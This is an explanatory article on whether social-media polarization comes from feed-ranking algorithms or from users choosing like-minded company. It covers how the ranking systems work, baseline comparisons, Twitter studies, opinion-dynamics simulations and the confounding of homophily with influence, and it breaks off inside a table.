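# Can online polarization be attributed to feed ranking rather than to users' choice of company?

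## What would it mean for a feed to cause polarization?

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) show each user a feed, a scrolling list of posts. Early feeds mostly showed the newest posts first. On today's large platforms, a machine-learning system picks and orders the posts, and another system suggests accounts to follow. Americans grew more politically divided as these systems spread, and many people connect the two. Barack Obama told an interviewer that people who get all their information through algorithms end up living in a bubble, and that this is part of why American politics is so polarized.

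Testing whether a feed causes polarization means saying what has become more polarized, which system is supposed to have caused it, and what would have happened otherwise.

### Divided opinions and divided company

Opinion polarization is the degree to which a population's opinions on an issue split into distant camps, regardless of who talks to whom. Suppose a town is debating whether to close its main street to cars. If most residents rate their support near 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, polarization is low. If half answer 1 and half answer 9, it is high, although the average is still 5. Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. Suppose a woman agrees with her neighbour about the street and most other things, but stops inviting him round after he puts up a sign for the other party. She has become more polarized in this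 sense, although her opinions are the same.

Homophily is people's own tendency to form ties and interact with those who resemble them. At a wedding with free seating, for example, cyclists drift towards other cyclists. Segregated interaction is the observed pattern in which most interactions join like-minded people, whatever produced it. If the host has drawn up a seating plan, a guest may also see cyclists talking to cyclists, and cannot tell from that alone whether they chose each other. Chance also produces some interaction between like-minded people. In a large town where 80 percent of people vote for one party and 20 percent for another, 68 percent of randomly drawn pairs will support the same party.

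People use "echo chamber" loosely for any of these. The term is more useful when it means only opinion polarization and segregated interaction occurring together. Either can change without the other, so evidence of one is not evidence of both.

### How a ranked feed is made

Feed ranking selects and orders the posts a user sees, usually by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Meta, which owns Facebook, and X have both published descriptions of their ranking systems, and the two systems follow much the same steps.

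The system first gathers candidate posts. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, Facebook collects all new posts from a user's friends, followed pages and joined groups, and a lightweight model then narrows these to about 500. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a separate system that looks for public posts from pages and groups the user may not follow. X ranks both kinds of post together. Its documentation for the "For You" feed, as of May 2026, describes one component that fetches recent posts from followed accounts and another that searches the whole platform for posts similar to those the user has engaged with.

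The ranking system then predicts how the user will react to each candidate post. X's model estimates the probability of fifteen reactions, including liking the post, replying to it, lingering on it and blocking its author. Meta says Facebook's ranking uses more than 100 prediction models, some of which draw on surveys asking users whether a post was worth their time. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) describes the basic logic as predicting a user's reaction from how similar users reacted to similar posts. Similarity here comes mostly from past behaviour. Narayanan adds that such a model can reconstruct users' age, gender or race from their behaviour even though nobody set out to infer them. It can presumably do the same with party, as long as supporters of different parties click on different things.

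The system then has to turn many predictions into one number. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of reaction × predicted probability of reaction)

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. The choice of weights can change which post ranks higher even when the predictions stay the same. In an invented example, a user will like a holiday photo with probability 0.10 and reply to it with probability 0.01, and will like a jibe at the other party with probability 0.04 and reply to it with probability 0.05. If a like and a reply both count 1, the photo scores higher, by 0.11 to 0.09. If a reply counts 10, the jibe scores higher, by 0.54 to 0.20. Outsiders often cannot check the weights. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* noted that the code X released in January 2026 did not appear to include them.

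Feeds mostly sort posts by score, with some adjustments. X lowers the scores of authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, and Facebook avoids showing many posts of the same type in a row. Few people scroll to the end, so the order largely determines their exposure, meaning the posts they are shown. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30 percent of the posts in their feeds.

Finally, the system records each like, reply and post scrolled past, and uses that record to make its next predictions. According to Narayanan, platforms rank by engagement because only engagement gives them feedback on every post, though a company may also care about revenue or users' long-term satisfaction. The individual predictions are rough. Users engage with fewer than 1 percent of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5 percent on TikTok. In aggregate, the systems do much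 better, both at finding posts with wide appeal and at matching niche posts to receptive users.

If a ranked feed polarizes its users, it does so as a by-product of predicting what they will react to, since no step in the ranking is designed to divide them politically.

### Who to follow

Account recommendation suggests people to follow or befriend rather than ranking posts, and it uses different predictions. Facebook's version is "People You May Know". According to Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system* (December 2024), the candidates include friends of the user's friends and members of the same groups. The system ranks them by predictions such as how likely the user is to send a friend request and how likely the other person is to accept it. One signal is the proportion of friends the two have in common. The ranking need not consider politics, but if a user's friends mostly vote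 one way, the friends of those friends probably do too.

Accepted suggestions become part of the follow network, the record of which users follow or have befriended which others. The interaction network is a separate record of who mentions, replies to or reposts whom. Many of the candidate posts for feed ranking come from the follow network, so a suggestion accepted in March can still affect what a user sees in October.

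The systems also overlap. One of the fifteen reactions that X's ranking model predicts is that the user will follow the post's author, so feed ranking also builds the follow network. In *The Myth of the Algorithm* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich trace these connections through search, content moderation and account recommendation, and conclude that "the algorithm" is really the entire system. A polarization study that switches off feed ranking therefore leaves in place a follow network that ranking and account recommendation helped to make.

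### The filter bubble and its rival

The best-known case against ranked feeds comes from Eli Pariser, an American political activist who popularized the term "filter bubble". In a 2011 talk, transcribed on Digitalcast, Pariser recalled being a progressive who deliberately befriended conservatives on Facebook, then noticed that they had disappeared from the feed. Facebook had registered more clicks on liberal friends' links than on conservative friends' links and had removed the conservatives without asking. Pariser and Kemerling's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the slides for a London lecture that June, describes three new features of the filter bubble. It is unique, invisible and passive, meaning that each user gets a different filter, cannot see it working and never chose it.

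The claim is that ranking narrows what people see, and that this narrowing then changes what they think or how they feel about the other side. Pariser's story illustrates only the narrowing, since nobody's opinion changes in it.

The rival explanation is that users choose their own company and the platform only makes that easier. This idea is older than ranked feeds. In 1996, Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson warned that the internet could split society into separate communities by making like-minded people easier to find. When Lada Adamic and Natalie Glance mapped the links between leading American political blogs during the 2004 election, they found that liberals linked mainly to liberals and conservatives to conservatives. The bloggers had chosen those links themselves, so this kind of segregation can arise without a ranked feed, though a ranked feed could still add to it.

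Pariser's own example shows that the result can't always be divided into a part caused by the algorithm and a part caused by users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of every 100 posts by Pariser's friends came from conservatives. A chronological feed would show 40 whatever Pariser clicked on. A ranked feed would also show 40 if the clicks were even, but only 5 if they were lopsided. Either replacing the ranking or evening out the clicks would bring back all 35 missing posts, so attributing 35 to each would count 70 missing posts where there are only 35. Narayanan objects to either-or explanations on similar grounds, since many effects of social media emerge from users and algorithms together.

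A narrower question can be answered: what would change if the same users, with the same clicking habits, had a different feed? In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) give a practical reason for framing it this way, which is that platforms and regulators have more control over the algorithm than over human behaviour. The two explanations also predict different answers. A different feed should noticeably reduce polarization if the filter bubble is a major cause, but leave it about the same if people's choice of company accounts for nearly all of it.

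### Compared with what?

Attribution, then, is a claim that an outcome would have differed by a stated amount had a named baseline feed been used. The baseline feed is the alternative, such as a chronological feed, against which a ranking system's effect is measured. For a polarization score *P*, a given population and a given stretch of time:

effect of ranking = *P*(ranked feed) − *P*(baseline feed)

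The effect of ranked feeds on polarization is the difference between how polarized people become with them and how polarized the same people would have become over the same period without them. Only one of these outcomes can be observed, so the other has to be estimated. A before-and-after comparison does not provide that estimate, because polarization might have changed anyway. If polarization rises by 7 points in a year of ranked feeds but would have risen by 5 without them, the effect of the feeds is 2 points.

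A feed's effect on polarization can only be defined relative to a baseline, such as another way of ordering posts. Suppose the polarization score would be 62 after a year of the present ranked feed, 60 after a year of chronological feeds, 62 under the previous version of the ranking, and 65 if everyone saw posts in order of overall popularity. The present ranking then raises polarization by 2 points compared with chronological feeds, leaves it unchanged compared with the previous ranking, and lowers it by 3 points compared with ordering by popularity. The claim that "the algorithm polarizes people" is ambiguous because it leaves out the baseline.

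Researchers most often use the chronological feed as the baseline, and sometimes they have a real one to study. When Twitter moved to a ranked timeline in 2016, it kept 1 percent of users on the chronological one. Tech Policy Press' *What Will Amplification Mean in Court?* describes a later study that used this group to compare how far political tweets reached under each system. The study measured the reach of tweets rather than their effect on users' attitudes.

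Chronological order is a convenient baseline but hardly a neutral one. Lum and Lazovich show this with a simulation of 100 accounts. In each round, every account posts a number that represents its current interests, drawn from the same bell curve. A ranking rule shows each account the posts closest to its own number, but gives certain favoured accounts a bonus unrelated to relevance. An account has a 5 percent chance of following any account it is shown. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich compared how often the favoured accounts appeared in the ranked feed with how often they would have appeared in a chronological feed of followed accounts.

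When the bonus had been in force all along, comparing the ranked feed with the chronological one showed no advantage for the favoured accounts, however large the bonus was. They had already gained extra followers, so they filled the chronological feed too. When the earlier rounds had no bonus, a large one gave the favoured accounts about four times as many appearances in the ranked feed as in the chronological one. The simulation is deliberately crude, with accounts that follow at random and have no politics, but the mechanism should carry over to real platforms. If years of ranking and account recommendation have filled a follow network with like-minded people, a chronological feed drawn from that network will also be one-sided, and switching to it may change little. A small difference would then mean that ranking adds little *now, given the network*, but the platform as a whole could still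 be responsible for polarization.

Facebook users can choose to see the newest posts first, but according to Meta, this option also removes recommended posts from accounts they do not follow. Comparing it with the default feed therefore measures the combined effect of changing the pool of posts and their order.

The definition should also specify a time period. Stray and colleagues note that in some experiments users took three to six months to adapt to a change, while journalists, politicians and rival platforms adjust at their own pace, so the effect after six weeks may differ considerably from the effect after two years. They also propose holding user behaviour constant when measuring how an algorithm distributes posts. That makes sense for measuring distribution, but it would exclude part of the effect on polarization, because a feed may change opinions through the new follows and habits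 it prompts.

Researchers, and platforms that European law requires to assess the risks of their recommendation systems, can use three kinds of evidence. Interaction records show who replied to, mentioned or reposted whom, and so how segregated the conversation was under the feeds people had at the time. Exposure audits record which posts a feed shows to volunteers or to sock-puppet accounts (automated accounts that researchers run), and can compare them with the posts in a baseline feed. Randomized experiments assign users to different feeds and later compare their attitudes, which comes closest to estimating the difference needed to attribute polarization to the feed.

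## Do polarization and segregated interaction rise and fall together?

Studies of online polarization have often used interaction records from Twitter because for years researchers could download them. These records show directly whom people interact with, but they show people's opinions indirectly at best. Treating a segregated conversation as a sign of a polarized population assumes that the two rise and fall together. *netseg* (2026), which describes a software package for measuring both, notes that the literature sometimes conflates them.

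Whether segregated interaction and opinion polarization always rise and fall together matters when judging a feed. Suppose replies between opposing camps double after a platform changes its ranking. If the two always move together, the new ranking has made the population less polarized. If they don't, it may only have produced more arguments between people who disagree as much as before.

### Ten months of impeachment tweets

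In 2016, Brazil's Congress impeached and removed President Dilma Rousseff. Supporters of the impeachment posted hashtags such as ForaDilma ("Dilma out"), while opponents, many of whom considered it a coup, used NaoVaiTerGolpe ("there will be no coup"). *Quantifying echo chamber effects in information spreading over political communication networks* (Cota, Ferreira and colleagues, 2019) studies tweets about the impeachment from 5 March to 31 December. The researchers searched for 323 keywords and kept tweets that mentioned another user and carried at least one hashtag classified as for, against or neutral. Four volunteers classified the hashtags, and at least three had to agree on each label. The researchers excluded retweets because reposting takes little effort and addresses nobody in particular.

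In *Inside the Echo Chamber*, Balsamo, Gelardi and colleagues (2019) split this collection of 2,066,042 mentions and 285,670 users into 43 weekly networks. They did the work at a five-day workshop, and it is best read as exploratory. A tweet against impeachment counts as +1, a tweet for it as −1 and a neutral one as 0. A user's weekly opinion is the average of their tweets that week, so someone who sent three tweets against impeachment and one for it would score 0.5. Each mention counts as an interaction between the sender and the person mentioned.

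To see how far people talked to those who agreed with them, Balsamo and colleagues defined the coherence of the network in week *t*:

*C*(*t*) = [1 / *W*(*t*)] × Σ *w*ᵢⱼ(*t*) × *f*(|*x*ᵢ(*t*) − *x*ⱼ(*t*)|), with *f*(*x*) = exp(−*x*)

Here *w*ᵢⱼ(*t*) is the number of times user *i* mentioned user *j* that week, *x*ᵢ(*t*) and *x*ⱼ(*t*) are their opinions, and *W*(*t*) is the total number of mentions. Each mention is scored for agreement, and coherence is the average score. A mention scores 1 if the two users have the same opinion, 0.37 if their opinions are 1 apart, and 0.14 if they are at opposite extremes.

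The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical population with two equal camps. The last column gives the coherence that would remain if opinions were assigned to users at random, so that half of all mentions crossed between camps.

| Opinions of the two camps | Mentions that cross camps | Variance of opinions | Coherence | Coherence with opinions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and +1 | 10% | 1 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
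| −1 and +1 | 30% | 1 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| −0.5 and +0.5 | 10% | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.68 |

When the share of cross-camp mentions rises from 10 to 30 percent, coherence drops from 0.91 to 0.74, but the variance of opinions, a standard measure of their spread, stays at 1. The population becomes much less segregated but remains just as polarized.

Coherence, however, depends on how far apart opinions are as well as on segregation. If both camps move halfway to the centre and everyone keeps mentioning the same people, coherence rises slightly, from 0.91 to 0.94, because the mentions that cross camps now join people who disagree less. A population in full agreement would score 1 no matter who talked to whom. The score therefore means little without a comparison to the shuffled version.

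Balsamo and colleagues made that comparison and two others. Their randomized network shuffles each week's opinions among that week's users, which removes any link between what people think and whom they address. They repeated this 100 times. Their mean-interaction model keeps the opinions but replaces each pair's weekly mentions with the pair's average over the whole period. Their mean-opinion model keeps the weekly mentions but gives each user one fixed opinion, the average of everything that user posted.

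Coherence in the real data was far above the shuffled level, so users addressed their own side more than they would by chance. Coherence fell over the ten months, but opinions did not converge. Their distribution had two peaks in every week. Balsamo and colleagues conclude that polarization and the dynamics of interaction "may evolve independently".

Balsamo and colleagues also followed eight hashtags, chosen for their popularity and how long they stayed in use, and compared the average opinion of each hashtag's senders with that of its recipients. The senders' average stayed close to the extremes, while the recipients' average drifted towards the middle for hashtags on both sides. The researchers take this to mean that slogans that had first circulated within one camp were now reaching the other, and that growing contact between the camps explains the fall in coherence.

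The contact between camps may not have been friendly. When a user tweets the hashtag NaoVaiTerGolpe at an opponent, it counts as a cross-camp interaction whether it starts a discussion or a hostile argument. The study did not measure affective polarization, which could even rise as interaction becomes less segregated.

A last measure asks how well the opinions a person receives predict the opinions that person expresses. It is the mutual information of the two:

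*MI*(*t*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) × ln [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*))]

where *x* is an opinion expressed, *y* an opinion received, and *p* how often each value or pair of values occurs that week. If the two are unrelated, mutual information is zero. In the Brazilian data it was higher every week than in networks with randomized interactions. Since it depends on sample size, and the number of users varied greatly, it cannot show whether the association grew or shrank. Balsamo and colleagues read it as a sign of social contagion, although in the invented population with camps at −1 and +1 it would be 0.37 with 10 percent of messages crossing camps and 0.08 with 30 percent, without anybody having changed their mind.

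### How far to trust the Brazilian result

Debate on the topic was intense for the first nine weeks, which included the largest street protests and the lower house's vote to impeach, and peaked at more than half a million tweets in a week. The numbers of tweets and users then fell drastically, so the weekly scores cover different sets of people.

A change of participants can lower coherence by itself. Suppose 1,000 users each send one message a week. 800 of them address only their own side, and the other 200 address the other side half the time, so 10 percent of messages cross camps. If 600 of the 800 stop posting, 400 users remain and 25 percent of messages cross. The remaining users address the same people as before and the camps are still at −1 and +1, but coherence falls from 0.91 to 0.78.

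The comparison models are consistent with this explanation. Real coherence did not differ significantly from the mean-opinion model, so the fall probably didn't come from people changing their minds. It also did not differ significantly from the mean-interaction model, which suggests that the fall didn't come from established pairs talking more or less than usual. The remaining explanation is a change in which pairs were active. Some of those may have been long-standing participants who began to address opponents, but the analysis did not follow a fixed group of users, so the number is unknown. The data support the claim that a debate as a whole can become less segregated while the opinions expressed in it remain two-peaked. They do not establish the stronger claim, made by Balsamo and colleagues, that people go in and out of echo chambers in response to events.

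The result also depends on which interactions are counted. Michael Conover and colleagues found that in networks from the 2010 US congressional elections, retweets were highly segregated while mentions were not (reviewed in Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026, *Opinion dynamics*). People usually repost what they endorse, but they mention opponents to argue with them. Leaving out retweets makes sense for studying conversation, but it excludes the behaviour in which segregation tends to be strongest, so Brazilians may have gone on reposting only their own side all year.

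The choice of time window also affects the result. When Cota and colleagues pooled the same collection over the whole period, they found a strong echo chamber, with a correlation of 0.89 between a user's position and the average position of the people that user mentioned (1 would be a perfect match). They calculated this only for 14,813 active users from a densely connected core, so the figure is not directly comparable with the weekly ones. Still, a single pooled score could not have shown that the pattern was weakening.

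The finding that opinions stayed polarized is based on hashtags, and this method produces some of the two-peaked shape in the results. People with mixed feelings about an impeachment have little reason to post a slogan about it, and anyone who posted only one classified tweet in a week could score only −1, 0 or +1. Cota and colleagues add that users sometimes hijack a hashtag to mean the opposite of what it originally meant, though their results held when they classified the neutral hashtags differently. The hashtags come from Brazilians who campaigned on Twitter, so they provide little evidence about Brazilians in general or about users who read and never posted.

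Balsamo and colleagues did not consider feed ranking, although Twitter made it the default in the second of the 43 weeks their data cover. Collection of the Brazilian tweets began on 5 March. The Next Web's *Twitter is now turning on its new algorithmic timeline for everyone* (2016) reported that users had noticed the ranked timeline switching on by default from as early as 15 March. Morris's *Twitter's Feed is No Longer Live* (2016), published in *Fortune* on 19 March, confirms that Twitter made it the default for its entire service that week and that the share of users who opted out was in the low single digits. Almost all of the data therefore come from a platform that ranked most people's feeds.

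Coherence fell after ranking arrived, but this doesn't establish that ranking caused the fall. Protests, votes in Congress and the collapse in activity all happened in the same months, and the data contain no comparable group of Brazilians who kept the old timeline. Ranking might have encouraged contact between the camps, discouraged it or made no difference. For the same reason, the data don't show whom Brazilians would have talked to without ranking.

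### More segregation, less polarization

Polarization and segregated interaction moved in opposite directions in a decade of tweets about climate change. Samantray and Pin (2019), in *Credibility of climate change denial in social media*, gathered 14.35 million original tweets by 3.6 million users from 2007 to 2017. They used a text classifier, which was right about 72 percent of the time, to judge whether each tweet accepted or rejected the statement that climate change is a real concern. They then gave each user the label that fitted most of their tweets.

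For each month, Samantray and Pin calculated the share of users mentioned by each camp who belonged to that same camp, then averaged the two shares, weighted by camp size. They call the result homophily, though it measures segregated interaction. They measured polarization from the month's tweets, including those that mentioned nobody. They scored each tweet +1 or −1 for its position, multiplied by the strength of its emotional language, and used a standard formula to measure how close the distribution of scores came to having two separate peaks. A value of 1 means two perfect peaks, and anything above 0.56 counts as two-peaked.

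Samantray and Pin used a Granger test, which checks whether the past of one series helps to predict the future of another. Over the long run, higher segregation predicted lower polarization later, the opposite of what the usual story about echo chambers suggests. Past polarization did not significantly help to predict segregation. A summary on BioMed Central's blog is titled *Echo chambers and polarization may not be the same phenomenon in social media*.

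Samantray and Pin explain the result with a model in which informed and misinformed people update their beliefs when they hear from others. In the model, more homophily increases polarization unless false information has no credibility at all. They infer that tweets denying climate change were largely not credible to the wider public. This is a leap, since they never measured credibility and the inference depends on the model being right. They also raise the possibility that sceptics who argue with believers become more convinced that the other side is misguided, in which case less contact would soften their views, but they doubt that many people behave this way.

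One simpler explanation to rule out first is that people merely calmed down, which can lower the polarization score without any change in their beliefs. Suppose two equal camps write every tweet with the same emotional strength, which gives a score of 1. If half the tweets on each side then become neutral in tone, the score drops to 0.5, below the threshold for two peaks.

The segregation score depends on the relative size of the camps. If users mention each other at random, the score is 0.50 when the camps are equal and 0.68 when they split 80 to 20. If many new believers joined Twitter, the score could rise even if people's preferences about whom to talk to stayed the same, and the emotional tone of the tweets could easily change too. Samantray and Pin acknowledge that a Granger test cannot rule out an unobserved cause of both series, but they consider one highly unlikely within their framework.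 That seems too confident given how much Twitter's membership changed between 2007 and 2017.

The climate study is therefore evidence that segregation and polarization do not always rise together, at least as researchers commonly measure them on Twitter. It is only weak evidence that segregation reduces polarization.

### Both can arise without a ranking system

Simulations can separate the ingredients more cleanly than tweets can, because the modeller decides what each person does. Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks*, simulated 1,000 agents whose opinions start out evenly spread between −1 and +1. No component of the model ranks posts or recommends accounts. Each agent's opinion *x*ᵢ changes at the rate

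d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = −*x*ᵢ + *K* × Σ *A*ᵢⱼ(*t*) × tanh(α*x*ⱼ)

The term −*x*ᵢ pulls an agent back to neutral when nobody is talking to it. The sum adds up the influence of the agent's current contacts (*A*ᵢⱼ is 1 for a contact and 0 otherwise), and *K* sets its strength. Tanh keeps the influence of each contact between −1 and +1. The number α represents how controversial the topic is. When α is high, even a contact with a moderate opinion has a strong influence.

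When an agent and its only contact both hold opinion 0.5 and *K* = 3, the agent's opinion on a controversial topic (α = 3) rises at a rate of about 2.2, so two moderates who agree make each other more extreme. If the contact holds −0.5 instead, the agent's opinion falls at a rate of about 3.2, towards the contact's side. On an uncontroversial topic (α = 0.05), the agent drifts towards neutral even when the contact agrees.

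In the model, homophily affects whom agents contact. An active agent picks another with a probability proportional to the distance between their opinions raised to the power −β. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β rises, it increasingly favours like-minded agents.

Baumann and colleagues found three outcomes in their model. With an uncontroversial topic, all opinions converged on neutral, even though agents preferred similar company (homophily, β = 2). With a controversial topic and no homophily, the whole population became extreme on the same side. With a controversial topic and strong homophily (β = 3), the population split into two opposed camps, and agents mostly had neighbours who shared their opinion. Polarization and an echo chamber therefore arose together from the same few rules, but homophily alone was not enough to produce polarization.

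In the simulation, as in Twitter debates about gun control, abortion and Obamacare, users' opinions tended to match those of the accounts they followed, and the most active users were also the most extreme. Ranking therefore isn't necessary to produce this pattern, though it may still have contributed to it on Twitter. Baumann and colleagues point out that β can include the effects of a platform's algorithms as well as people's own preferences, and the model behaves the same either way.

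Other assumptions about disagreement lead to a different relationship. In *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks*, Donkers and Ziegler (2025) simulated agents that exchange posts written by a language model. An agent moves towards posts close enough to its own position and away from posts too far from it. Complete segregation limited extreme polarization, while moderate mixing encouraged it. Networks could also become segregated while opinions were only moderately polarized, so Donkers and Ziegler warn that network studies may systematically overestimate how extreme people's views are.

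The contrast with the model of Baumann and colleagues comes largely from how each model treats contact with opponents. In their model, such contact always pulls an agent back. In that of Donkers and Ziegler, it can push the agent further away, so an agent that never meets opponents can't be pushed. Experiments give limited support for this repulsion. Starnini and colleagues describe one by Károly Takács and colleagues (2016), who showed participants opinions at various distances from their own. People moved towards the other opinion more often than away from it, and disagreement alone did not reliably repel them. A 2024 follow-up found weak evidence of repulsion, and only where strong disagreement coincided with an ideological difference. Contact therefore probably does not polarize people as the simulation requires in most everyday disagreements, though political arguments online may be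 among the exceptions.

### How widely researchers accept the separation

It is now fairly standard to define polarization and segregated interaction separately, and Starnini and colleagues do so. They also distinguish echo chambers from networks that split into clear groups whose members do not particularly share opinions, as might happen if people befriended their neighbours or colleagues regardless of politics. They conclude from models that echo chambers "tend to co-occur with polarization rather than directly cause it", because simpler mechanisms, such as reinforcement among like-minded people, produce both.

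This agreement is less independent than it looks. Michele Starnini co-wrote the review, both Brazilian studies and the simulation by Baumann and colleagues, and Abhishek Samantray worked on both the weekly Brazilian analysis and the climate study. This overlap does not make the findings wrong, but a handful of people supplied much of the case for separation.

The review cites a study of Reddit during the 2016 US election by Gianmarco De Francisci Morales and colleagues, who found that supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton preferred to interact with the opposing side. This gives some support to the idea that groups can be politically divided without interacting mainly among themselves.

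Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the broadest view of the evidence in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, which covers 129 quantitative studies. Of these, 76 supported the existence of echo chambers on social media, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. The results depended largely on the method. Studies of homophily and of networks tended to find echo chambers, while surveys and studies of everything people read and watch, including newspapers and television, tended not to.

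Hartmann and colleagues describe the 76 studies as showing clusters of users around shared values or beliefs. This is evidence of segregated interaction, which is different from finding that a population's opinions had moved apart, let alone that a platform had moved them. Nearly a third of all the studies reviewed associated echo chambers with polarization, but the review, the largest survey of the question, describes the relationship as complex and often correlational rather than causal. Hartmann and colleagues call for research into the causal links, so they evidently did not consider the question settled.

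Several long-running studies report rising polarization on Twitter. According to Starnini and colleagues, Kiran Garimella and Ingmar Weber (2017) found a consistent increase over more than seven years, and James Flamino and colleagues (2023) found an increase among influential accounts between the 2016 and 2020 US elections. Max Falkenberg and colleagues (2022) found that polarization over climate change had increased along with right-wing activity on the topic, which is hard to reconcile with the declines in Samantray and Pin's series.

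These results show that online divisions can deepen for years. They are weaker evidence on whether opinions and company change together, because studies of this kind commonly infer a user's politics from the accounts that user follows or reposts. If a conservative stops reposting liberals, this method may rate the user as more conservative and the network as more segregated, so both scores rise even if the user's views haven't changed. Starnini and colleagues stress that opinions and exposure must be inferred independently before researchers can test whether they are correlated.

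In an experiment by Sara Hobolt and colleagues (2024), British participants recruited from a representative sample discussed immigration policy over Zoom in groups that were either politically alike or mixed. After talking in like-minded groups, people held more extreme opinions and felt colder towards the other side relative to their own. Talking in mixed groups reduced this affective polarization. Because the researchers decided who met whom, polarized people seeking each other out cannot explain the difference.

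Segregated company can therefore polarize people, at least in a short, live discussion, so we cannot conclude that segregation is harmless. Polarization and segregation could still move separately across a whole population, where news events, party leaders and the arrival and departure of users also affect the opinions on display. An increase in conversation across party lines is relevant to polarization, but a platform that finds one still needs to measure separately what its users think and how they feel about the people they are now talking to.

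## Why can a record of who talks to whom not show the cause?

In the Zoom experiment, the researchers decided who talked to whom, whereas on a social media platform, users choose some of their company and the platform influences the rest. People who talk to each other may also have already agreed. All of these factors shape the interaction network, and different causes can produce the same network.

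### Friends who already agree

In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) start from a question parents ask: "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Two friends, Ian and Joey, might both jump for several reasons. Joey may have inspired Ian. They may have become friends because they both love roller coasters, and the taste for thrills behind that love may also make them jump. Or the bridge may be collapsing under both of them. The reason matters because restraining Joey protects Ian only if Ian is following Joey's example.

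Shalizi and Thomas express the problem as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Applied to political opinions, it has these arrows:

- Each man's hidden traits affect his opinions, both last week and this week.
- Both men's hidden traits affect whether they are friends.
- Ian's opinion last week affects Ian's opinion this week.
- If they are friends, Joey's opinion last week may also affect Ian's opinion this week.

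The last arrow is influence, which Shalizi and Thomas call contagion. It is hard to measure because another route connects the same two opinions:

Joey's opinion last week ← Joey's traits → friendship ← Ian's traits → Ian's opinion this week

Similar people are more likely to become friends, so a study that looks only at friends will find an association between their opinions even if neither friend has influenced the other. Selecting only friends creates this association, which may not exist among all possible pairs of people. Statisticians call friendship a collider here because both people's traits affect whether they become friends.

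Suppose half the population distrusts official advice. In any week, 90 percent of these people post against a vaccination campaign, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. Friends share an attitude 80 percent of the time, and nobody influences anybody. Among people whose friend posted last week, 69 percent will post this week, compared with 31 percent of those whose friend did not. This gap of 38 points looks like influence but comes entirely from homophily, the tendency of similar people to be friends.

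Shalizi and Thomas prove that when hidden traits affect both whom people talk to and how they behave, data on ties and behaviour cannot separate influence from homophily (the tendency to form ties with similar people) without strong further assumptions. A larger sample does not help, since exactly the same data can arise with or without influence.

Homophily and influence together can also make it look as if people's traits cause their choices. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network of two types of people who mostly befriended their own type. Everyone began with one of two choices, picked by coin toss. At each step, a random person copied a random friend, with rare exceptions. Type had no effect on choice, yet after 3,000 steps one choice was clearly associated with one type. In a run that they tracked over time, the association reversed direction. A researcher who surveyed people only once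 could easily conclude that their type causes their opinions.

In the remaining combination, where people influence each other and their opinions affect whom they befriend, the network will look homophilous. Any two of the three mechanisms can therefore produce the same pattern as the third.

### Adding the feed to the graph

Shalizi and Thomas's graph does not include a ranking system. On a platform, Ian can usually reply only to posts he has seen, so the graph needs to include his exposure to posts and whatever determines it. Ian's traits affect his clicks, and feed ranking uses those clicks to determine which posts he sees. Those posts affect whom he replies to and follows, and may also affect his opinions directly. Any change in his opinions then affects his later clicks, which feed back into the ranking.

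Feed ranking may therefore affect both interaction and opinion, which would make it a confounder. Suppose Ian's feed starts showing him more angry posts from his own side. He replies to some of them, and reading them makes him more hostile to the other side. His replies to allies and his hostility rise together, even if writing the replies had no effect on him. A researcher who has only the replies might conclude that talking to allies made him hostile.

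Comparing users with one-sided feeds to users with mixed feeds doesn't show whether feed ranking causes polarization. The ranking gave them different feeds because they had behaved differently, so they probably held different opinions to begin with.

Researchers might compare users who follow similar accounts to remove the effect of their taste in company, but this can also remove part of the feed's effect. If the feed led a user to follow some of those accounts, those follows are a mediator, a step through which the feed changes the user's opinions. If researchers don't hold follows constant, however, their estimate of the feed's effect also includes the effect of the user's own taste.

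The follow network alone rarely shows whether the platform suggested a follow or the user sought it out. *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (2026) points out that account recommendation relies on the same things that lead people to make friends anyway, such as mutual friends and shared interests. The two kinds of follow can therefore look the same.

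*Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) studies likes on local news posts on VKontakte, a Russian platform. Likes from friends of a user's friends helped to predict the user's own likes, perhaps because the platform showed users those likes. The researchers call this explanation conjectural because they could not observe users' feeds or how the platform ranked posts.

### Different feeds, the same replies

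To see how much the missing exposure can matter, suppose a platform has two equally large camps and 30 percent of replies go to the opposing camp, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

In one possible world, users see 10,000 posts, 3,000 from opponents and 7,000 from allies. They answer both at the ordinary rate of 1 percent, so they write 30 replies to opponents and 70 to allies.

In another world, only 10 percent of the posts shown come from the other camp, but users answer them 3.86 times as readily as posts from their own camp, perhaps because they enjoy an argument. They write about 39 replies to opponents and 90 to allies, so 30 percent of replies again cross camps. The second world has more replies in total, but a lower overall reply rate would remove that difference.

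The general relationship is

share of replies that cross camps = *er* / (*er* + 1 − *e*)

where *e* is the share of shown posts that cross camps and *r* is how readily users answer opponents compared with allies. The interaction network gives the left-hand side. That is one equation with two unknowns, so infinitely many combinations of feed and user fit it. The table adds a third world, in which the feed is even and the users avoid their opponents. The last column gives the result of switching to a feed in which half the posts cross camps, if users' readiness to reply stayed the same.

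| Shown posts that cross camps | Readiness to answer opponents, relative to allies | Replies that cross camps | Replies that would cross with an even feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.43 | 30% | 30% |
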